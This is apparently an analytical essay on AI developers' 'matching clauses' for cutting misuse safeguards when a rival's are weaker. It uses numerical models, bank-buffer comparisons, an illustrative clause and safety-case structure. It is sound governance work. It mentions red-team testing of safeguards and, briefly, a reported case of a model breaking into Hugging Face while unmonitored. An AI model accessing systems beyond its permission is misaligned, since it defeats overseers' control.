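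### How honest errors push safeguards down

A developer's safeguards can also weaken when its rival's haven't changed. Suppose the rival stays at *r*, and at each review the developer's estimate is too high or too low by *e*, with equal probability and independently of the last error. The permitted level is then *r* + *m* + *e* after a high estimate and *r* + *m* − *e* after a low one.

Let *s* be the developer's average level, which lies between those two. A high reading moves the developer up by *u* times the gap above it, and a low reading moves it down by *d* times the gap below it. Once the average has settled, the expected movement is zero:

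½ × *u* × (*r* + *m* + *e* − *s*) − ½ × *d* × (*s* − *r* − *m* + *e*) = 0.

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = *r* + *m* − *e* × (*d* − *u*) / (*d* + *u*).

The last term is a bias caused entirely by the difference in speeds. With the rival at 0.60 and a margin of 0.05, the developer should average 0.65.

| Speeds | Average if *e* = 0.05 | Average if *e* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Down at once, up slowly (*d* = 1, *u* = 0.1) | 0.609 | 0.568 |
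| Equal speeds | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Down slowly, up at once (*d* = 0.1, *u* = 1) | 0.691 | 0.732 |

An error of 0.05 uses up most of the margin, and an error of 0.10 puts the developer below its rival on average. The developer is below its rival more often than that average suggests. With an error of 0.10, one low reading immediately drops the developer to 0.55, and successive high readings then raise it to 0.57, 0.588 and 0.604. It needs three high readings in a row to get back above the rival, so it is less protective than the rival after seven reviews out of eight.

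This can happen even though the estimates are right on average and the developer follows its rule exactly. An outsider who checked the individual reviews would find some estimates too high and some too low, as expected, and might well approve every review.

The formula assumes that errors vary from month to month. If testers have the same blind spot every month, the developer's level will settle near *r* + *m* − *e* or *r* + *m* + *e* and stay there, however fast the developer relaxes or restores safeguards. If the developer can never restore a safeguard, *u* = 0 and the formula gives *r* + *m* − *e*. One low reading is enough to take the developer to that level permanently.

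### Two developers tracking each other

The bias is more dangerous when two developers each treat the other as the rival. If the margin is smaller than the bias, each tends to settle on weaker safeguards than the other's. They can't both do so, so both keep weakening their safeguards. Preventing this requires a margin larger than the bias.

A margin larger than the bias is not sufficient, because the two companies' levels drift apart by chance, and the drift works like extra measurement error. Suppose *e* = 0.10 with the same fast cuts and slow returns, so that the bias is 0.082, and the margin is 0.085. If A and B are both at 0.70, a high reading raises either of them by 0.0185 and a low one lowers it by 0.015, so on average both rise slightly. But if B has slipped to 0.65, A falls by 0.065 after a low reading and rises by only 0.0135 after a high one, an average loss of about 0.026. B gains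 only about 0.014 on average, because it climbs slowly, so their combined level falls.

Random errors keep reopening gaps like this. If the companies review each other at the same time every month and make independent errors, each still loses about 0.02 a year with a margin of 0.085. They would need a margin of nearly 0.09 to stop the steady fall. Even then they would spend time below 0.90. Neither has any reason to go above its own standard, so near the top, high readings don't offset the cuts caused by low ones.

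As in the previous section's spiral, a margin as large as the maximum error (0.10 here) stops the fall, because a developer is then never allowed to go below the other company's true level, whatever its reading. But real errors have no clear maximum, and a developer that sets its margin to cover its usual error will sometimes make a larger one.

### Bank buffers that fall overnight

Banking has a rule that loosens faster than it tightens. Since 2010, international standards have included a countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra shareholders' money that banks must hold in ordinary or boom times so that they can absorb losses in a slump. Cuts to the buffer take effect immediately, but regulators give banks up to 12 months' notice of increases, as BIS's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* explains.

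The return can take much longer than the notice period. The Basel Committee sets these standards, and its *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) describes what regulators did after the pandemic began. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to 0%, although the buffer had been due to rise to 2% that December. It did not announce a return to 1% until December 2021, and the 2% rate took effect only in July 2023. Sweden also cut its buffer in March 2020, from 2.5% to 0%, and reached 2% in June 2023.

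Hong Kong's capital buffer kept falling. *Capital buffer announced* (2019), a government notice, reported a cut from 2.5% to 2% "with immediate effect" in October 2019 because the economy had deteriorated. Five years later, HKMA, the city's monetary authority, listed the buffer at 0.5%. The Czech central bank, by contrast, cut its buffer in steps, never reached zero, and began rebuilding it in 2021.

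The regulators were not necessarily wrong to cut the buffer quickly and restore it slowly. It exists for use in bad times, and a bank that had to rebuild it in a hurry might stop lending. Safeguards against misuse are different, because a rival's lapse makes the world more dangerous and a developer that matches it adds to the danger. Banks also have a legal minimum of capital beneath the buffer, and a public authority decides when to release the buffer, whereas under a matching clause the decision is usually made by the company that saves money from the cut. Still, the bank cases show that even a public authority with a published target can take three years to return to it, although much of that delay was deliberate.

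The banking remedies need some adjustment before a developer can use them. Authorities in the European Union must say how long they expect a buffer release to last and justify that period, and a similar duty would be useful for developers. But the stated periods tend to be minimums. The Bank of England expected to hold its buffer rate at zero for at least 12 months, and Poland's policy is to wait at least two years before restoring its buffer. Minimums reassure banks that they won't have to rebuild their buffers too soon, whereas the public needs to know the latest date by which a developer will restore its safeguards.

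### Ways to bring safeguards back

The table compares the remedies on the two examples above: the rival's one-month lapse, and a steady rival at 0.60 that the developer misreads by 0.10 in either direction. Unless the table gives another value, the developer lowers its safeguards immediately, restores 10% of the gap each month and keeps a margin of 0.05.

| Remedy | Level a year after the lapse | Average with the steady rival |
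|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Equal slow speeds (*d* = *u* = 0.1) | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Expiry after three months, with full return | 0.90 | 0.57 if the developer keeps renewing |
| Automatic full return (*u* = 1) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Margin of 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Safeguard kept ready (*u* = 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Slow cuts and full return (*d* = 0.1, *u* = 1) | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Relaxing and restoring safeguards at the same speed removes the bias, but the speed still matters. If the developer closes the whole gap at every review, it averages 0.65 but spends half its time at 0.75 and half at 0.55, which is below the rival's level. If it closes 10% of the remaining gap each time, its errors mostly cancel out before they do much damage, and a brief lapse by the rival barely affects it. However, moving slowly weakens deterrence. In the previous section's payoff model, a developer had to match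 about 54% of a cut to make it unprofitable. At 10% a month that takes eight reviews, so a rival could profit from a cut for most of a year.

If a company sets an expiry date when it relaxes its safeguards, they return unless somebody produces fresh evidence that the rival's safeguards are still weak. Otherwise, somebody inside the company has to propose restoring them and giving up a saving that everyone has got used to. An expiry date works well when the rival's lapse is brief. It does nothing about the bias if the rival's safeguards stay weak and renewal becomes a formality, and it is useless if the company hasn't kept the means to restore its own safeguards by that date.

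Restoring safeguards automatically when the rival improves is the most natural fit for a matching clause, since the reason for the cut has gone. The weakness is that someone has to notice the improvement. A developer with lower costs has little reason to look hard, though the rival has good reason to publicise its new filters if that will raise a competitor's costs.

A larger margin is the simplest remedy, and the only one of these that works without faster restoration or slower cuts. It corrects the average, but recovery from a lapse is still slow, and the developer is still at 0.85 after a year. It also lets the rival make a larger cut before anyone responds.

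A developer can restore a safeguard faster if it keeps the safeguard ready to switch on. Cunningham and colleagues tested their new filter in shadow deployment, in which a system processes real traffic without affecting what users see. A developer that had relaxed a filter could keep running it this way, so its staff would know how it performed on current conversations and could let it block again within days. This would take little computing, since Anthropic puts the extra computing for the new filters at about 1%. The only benefit of relaxing the filter would be avoiding its wrongful refusals, but those may be what customers were complaining about.

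The same approach fails for monitoring that uses 20% as much computing power as the models, because running all of it in the background saves nothing. A developer could instead monitor a random 5% of the work, using about 1% as much computing power as the models, and keep the response team in practice. That would preserve the skills and the software but not the spare computing power, so the developer would have to reserve some or agree in advance which work to stop when full monitoring returns. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Sampling might have missed that break-in too, so partial monitoring is a way to restore full monitoring faster but a poor substitute for it.

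Cutting safeguards slowly and restoring them fully scores best in the table, and it reverses the usual pattern of fast relaxation and slow restoration. The developer gives up some savings while it waits to see whether a rival's lapse will last, and it spends money keeping its safeguards ready. No choice of speeds helps once weights are published or people can no longer read a model's reasoning. A rival's lapse may end in a month, so it is a bad reason to publish weights or give up readable reasoning.

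## Drafting a matching clause and checking its use

The clause below combines these remedies with the earlier rules on measuring, estimating and limiting a cut. It starts from section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework and adds what that section doesn't specify. It is an illustration, not any company's policy, and a real developer would have to justify its own numbers.

> 1. The company may lower its safeguards against biological misuse if a rival's model has weaker ones. This clause does not apply to any other capability area, to the security of model weights or to checks against misaligned behaviour.
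> 2. The company must name one rival model for the comparison. That model must be currently available to the public, run on the rival's own servers and have crossed the same capability threshold as the company's model.
> 3. One independent team must attack both products in the same way and report the share of serious attempts each product stops, as a range, separately for skilled and unskilled attackers.
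> 4. The company must calculate the matching point from the high ends of the ranges for the rival's level and the harm ratio. For both groups of attackers, the low end of the company's own range must stay at least 0.05 above that point and above the high end of the rival's range.
> 5. All cuts under this clause combined may add at most 20 successful misuses per 1,000 serious attempts, counted in successes on the rival's model. The company must use the lowest plausible estimate of how many misusers would switch models.
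> 6. The company must publish its calculation before it makes a cut. Permission for the cut ends after 90 days, or earlier if the company releases a more capable model. Renewal requires new tests.
> 7. When permission ends, the company must restore its original level of safeguards within 14 days. If the rival improves sooner, the company must raise its safeguards to the newly calculated level within 14 days. If it misses either deadline, it must withdraw the model's biological abilities until it has complied.

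### Reasons for the choices

The illustration is narrower than OpenAI's clause, which covers biological and chemical weapons together. It leaves out weight security and misaligned behaviour because a rival's lapse in those areas does not give attackers a ready substitute for the developer's model.

Naming one rival model prevents a company from inventing a composite with one competitor's abilities and another's weak filters. The other conditions exclude internal models, which attackers can't switch to, and open-weight models, which a company could use to justify almost any cut to its own safeguards.

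The measure should be familiar to OpenAI's staff. For each safeguard it selects, OpenAI already commits to identifying a way to measure its efficacy and a threshold it must meet. The illustration uses the same kind of number for OpenAI's whole product and for the rival's.

Using the high end of the rival's range accounts for uncertainty about the rival today. The margin covers later changes, such as an improvement by the rival that nobody notices until the next review. The August version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which offers sample wording for developers, instead applied safety margins "based on uncertainty levels". A company that used the middle of the range would need that kind of margin, at least as wide as the error. METR does not present its sample as a recommendation, but it has put the text in the public domain, so anyone drafting a clause can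 borrow from it.

The overall-risk test replaces OpenAI's word "meaningfully" with a number. It also counts all cuts together, so a company can't get around it by dividing a large cut into several small ones.

METR's November version is also useful for setting the expiry date. It requires the developer to repeat its full risk assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, including one for a model that has not changed since the last report. That exception would be a mistake in a matching clause, because the rival's safeguards may have improved while the developer's own model stayed the same. Ninety days is also safer than six months, because a rival can change its filters in a few hours.

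### The clause applied to one case

Suppose a developer's safeguard level is 0.90 and its rival's is between 0.50 and 0.70 according to tests. The harm ratio, *h*, is 1.5, the margin is 0.05, and each developer's level is the same for skilled and unskilled attackers.

Under a loose reading, the developer could take the midpoint of the rival's range, 0.60, add the margin and fall to 0.65. It could then announce that it was still more protective than its rival.

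The illustrative clause requires the careful reading, which puts the rival's level at 0.70. The matching point, where misusers would find the two models equally attractive, is then 1 − 0.30/1.5 = 0.80. Adding the margin of 0.05 gives 0.85.

To compare the two readings, suppose the rival's true level is 0.60. As before, assume that switchers make 800 of 1,000 serious attempts a year and that the other 200 are split evenly between attempts tied to each model. The table counts harm in successful misuses of the rival's model.

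| Developer's level | Harm by switchers | Harm by people tied to the developer | Harm by people tied to the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, no change | 320 | 15 | 40 | 375 |
| 0.85, careful reading | 320 | 22.5 | 40 | 382.5 |
| 0.65, loose reading | 420 | 52.5 | 40 | 512.5 |

The careful cut raises harm by 2% and the loose one by 37%. Most of the difference comes from the switchers, who stay with the rival after the careful cut but move to the developer after the loose one. 280 of them succeed on the developer's model, compared with 320 on the rival's, but each success does 1.5 times as much damage.

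The loose reading mistakenly uses the midpoint of the rival's range and ignores the harm ratio. Correcting only one of these mistakes helps, but it still leaves the developer exposed if the rival is at the top of its range.

| Rule, each with a margin of 0.05 | Permitted level | Added harm if the rival is at 0.50 | At 0.60 | At 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, harm ratio ignored | 0.65 | 57.5 | 137.5 | 217.5 |
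| High end, harm ratio ignored | 0.75 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 82.5 |
| Midpoint, harm ratio included | 0.78 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 37.5 |
| High end, harm ratio included | 0.85 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Under the careful reading, the added harm is the same across the rival's range because the switchers don't move anywhere within it. They would not move until the rival's level passed 0.775, so the margin leaves some room for the rival to improve before the developer reacts.

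The developer still has to pass the overall-risk test. With 800 switchers, the cut to 0.85 adds 7.5, which is under the limit of 20. But if the evidence is also consistent with only 200 switchers and 400 people tied to each model, the same cut adds 400 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 30, which exceeds the limit. The lowest level that keeps the increase within the limit is then about 0.87.

The developer must also prove that its own safeguards are as strong as it says. If testers make 200 attempts on its product, the score could be off by about 0.04 either way by chance. The developer would then have to score about 0.89 to show that it was above 0.85, which leaves almost no room to cut its safeguards. With 2,000 attempts, a score of about 0.865 would be enough. A developer that wants to make the full cut when only a small one is permitted therefore has to pay for a lot of testing, and it may reasonably decide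 that the saving isn't worth it.

### A reviewer's list

A board member, official or journalist can check how a company uses such a clause without repeating the tests. Five failures matter most, and each leaves signs in what the company publishes or declines to publish.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The reference model is less capable | The calculation has no harm ratio, or sets it to 1 without a trial of both models |
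| An average hides a weak dimension | The company gives one overall score, or cuts a safeguard on which the rival is stronger |
| The cut spreads to other capability areas | The company changed a filter, a monitoring team or an account rule that several areas share, and tested only one of them |
| The margin is smaller than the error | The rival's level appears as a single number, or the company used the midpoint with a margin narrower than half the range |
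| The return has no date | The announcement says when the cut starts but not when it ends, or a renewal relies on old tests |

A reviewer can easily miss that the reference model is less capable, because the company's statement about safeguards may still be true. In the worked case, ignoring the harm ratio lowers the permitted level from 0.85 to 0.75. The reviewer should ask which misuse the company tested and whether the rival's model could complete the same dangerous steps with its safeguards off.

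An average can hide poor results against one group of attackers, just as it can hide poor results from one safeguard. Suppose four-fifths of attempts are crude and the developer stops 95% of them, but it stops only 45% of the skilled fifth. Its overall level is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85, exactly what the careful reading permits. Yet more than half of the attempts by skilled attackers, who are the most likely to build a weapon, get through. The illustrative clause therefore requires separate results.

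Cutting safeguards in one capability area can unintentionally weaken them in another. A company might retrain its model to refuse fewer biology questions and find that it also refuses fewer questions about hacking. Or it might assign fewer people to check flagged biology conversations, when the same people also check suspected cyberattacks. The reviewer should ask for test results in every tracked area from before and after the change. If the cyber score has fallen too, the company has made a cut that the clause doesn't allow, even if it didn't mean to.

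The margin is quick to check. In the worked case, the rival's range extends 0.10 either side of its midpoint, twice the margin of 0.05, so a developer that starts from the midpoint may end up below its rival. Cutting safeguards quickly and restoring them slowly makes this worse over several reviews.

Even a careful cut can increase harm if the clause sets no date for restoring the safeguards. Suppose the rival recovers to 0.90. If the developer also returns to 0.90, harm is 145 a year. If it stays at 0.85, its model is far more attractive than the rival's, and harm is 212.5 a year, almost 50% higher. If it had made the loose cut to 0.65 and stayed there, harm would be 482.5 a year. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that the developer could restore its safeguards on the promised date, such as recent results from a filter it has kept running in the background.

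Companies can also report the result in a flattering way. The careful cut raises total harm by 2%, but it raises the harm done with the developer's own model by 50%, from 15 to 22.5. Both figures are correct, but a company that publishes only the first leaves out the harm it is responsible for.

### Documenting the comparison in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries and argue that AI companies should borrow more from those industries' assurance methods, including attention to a system's whole life. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a matching clause, the objective would be the limit on added risk, and the scope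 would be one capability area, one pair of models and one 90-day period.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing example. In it, a hypothetical developer has to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones it can test, for instance that the harmful requests in its tests resemble those of real misusers, and that its testers are more competent than the novices it is worried about. Each test produces a curve relating the time a tester spends evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests answered. A model then estimates risk from these curves and the amount of time real novices would be willing to spend.

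A developer could arrange its comparison with a rival in the same way. In the worked case, the main claim would be that a cut from 0.90 to 0.85 for 90 days keeps the added harm within the limit and still leaves the rival's model as the easier target. This claim would depend on five smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's level is at most 0.70 | Attacks on the rival's product, with an allowance for monitoring the testers couldn't see | A new filter, or proof of stronger monitoring |
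| The harm ratio is at most 1.5 | A controlled trial of both models with safeguards off | A task that only the developer's model can do |
| The developer's own level is at least 0.85 after the cut | Attacks on the product as customers will use it | A newly published jailbreak |
| Other safeguards are unchanged | Results in the other capability areas from before and after | A fall in any of them |
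| The developer can restore its safeguards in 14 days | A rehearsal, and a filter running in the background | Staff or computing power moved elsewhere |

Clymer and colleagues also describe a way to test the developer's own monitoring. Banning testers' accounts mid-test makes the results erratic, so their hypothetical developer lets the testers continue, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores. A separate team estimates how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. A developer can do this only for its own product, since it doesn't know when a rival would have banned them.

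As a precaution, they recommend testers who are more skilled than real misusers. This is safe when a developer tests its own product, because the safeguards will look weaker than they are. But if such testers make a rival's safeguards look weaker too, the developer can justify cutting its own further. Using one team for both products removes some of this bias, but not all of it if one product is much better at stopping amateurs than experts. The developer should therefore also test the rival's product with people of ordinary ability, and use whichever score rates the rival's safeguards higher.

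In the example safety case, the developer keeps testing after release, watches for new jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and corrects its safeguards before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for a correction, which they call an arbitrary placeholder, and require the developer to forecast risk at least that far ahead. In a matching clause, the margin similarly depends on the return deadline. If the developer needs 14 days to restore its safeguards, it has to show that the rival is unlikely to go from 0.70 to beyond 0.775 in that time, or widen the margin.

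OpenAI has begun to use similar documents for training. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the company's September guidelines require someone from another team to write a dissent identifying possible flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Each senior reviewer can veto the run, and auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem might invalidate the argument, a plan for pausing the affected runs takes effect.

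These rules would suit a matching clause well, with restoring safeguards taking the place of the pause. They would add a required written dissent and a veto for reviewers to section 4.3, which already sets conditions for an adjustment. The dissenter would be particularly useful, since nobody else inside the company has much reason to argue that the rival is better than it looks. But the reviewers with vetoes are the company's own research and safety leaders, who share its interest in lower costs. Outside assessors like those in OpenAI's November pilot could check the developer's half of the comparison, though they would have no special access to the rival.

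### The objection that the precision is false

A sceptic could fairly say that this arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. Nobody has measured how many misusers switch between models. A harm ratio for biological weapons has to come from harmless stand-ins, and a company can adjust either figure until it gets the answer it wants. A level of 0.85 may also impress a board that would have questioned a plain statement that the cut seemed safe. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

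The objection is right about the decimals, and a company should round every result towards stronger safeguards. But a vague clause requires the same judgements. A company that promises only to stay "more protective" than its rival still has to decide which rival it means and how strong that rival's safeguards are. If it doesn't mention the harm ratio, it has in effect set the ratio to 1. If it says that a cut won't meaningfully increase risk, it has assumed something about how many people would switch. It has made these choices without showing them to anyone, and possibly without noticing them.

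Writing the choices down lets other people find the mistakes. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument that a model is too weak to add much cyber risk, and describes this as an attempt to make explicit an argument that developers' tests already implied. *Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that making an argument explicit helps developers and outsiders see where it falls short. In the worked case, an outsider who reads only "we remain more protective" has nothing to dispute, but could object to the midpoint of 0.60 and the harm ratio of 1 if the company stated them.

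If the rival's level is 0.70 and the harm ratio is 2 instead of 1.5, the matching point is 0.85, and the margin raises the permitted level to 0.90, the developer's current level. A company that can't tell whether the ratio is 1.5 or 2 therefore can't tell whether it may cut its safeguards. The illustrative clause would require it to keep its safeguards unchanged, while a vague clause would let it cut them.
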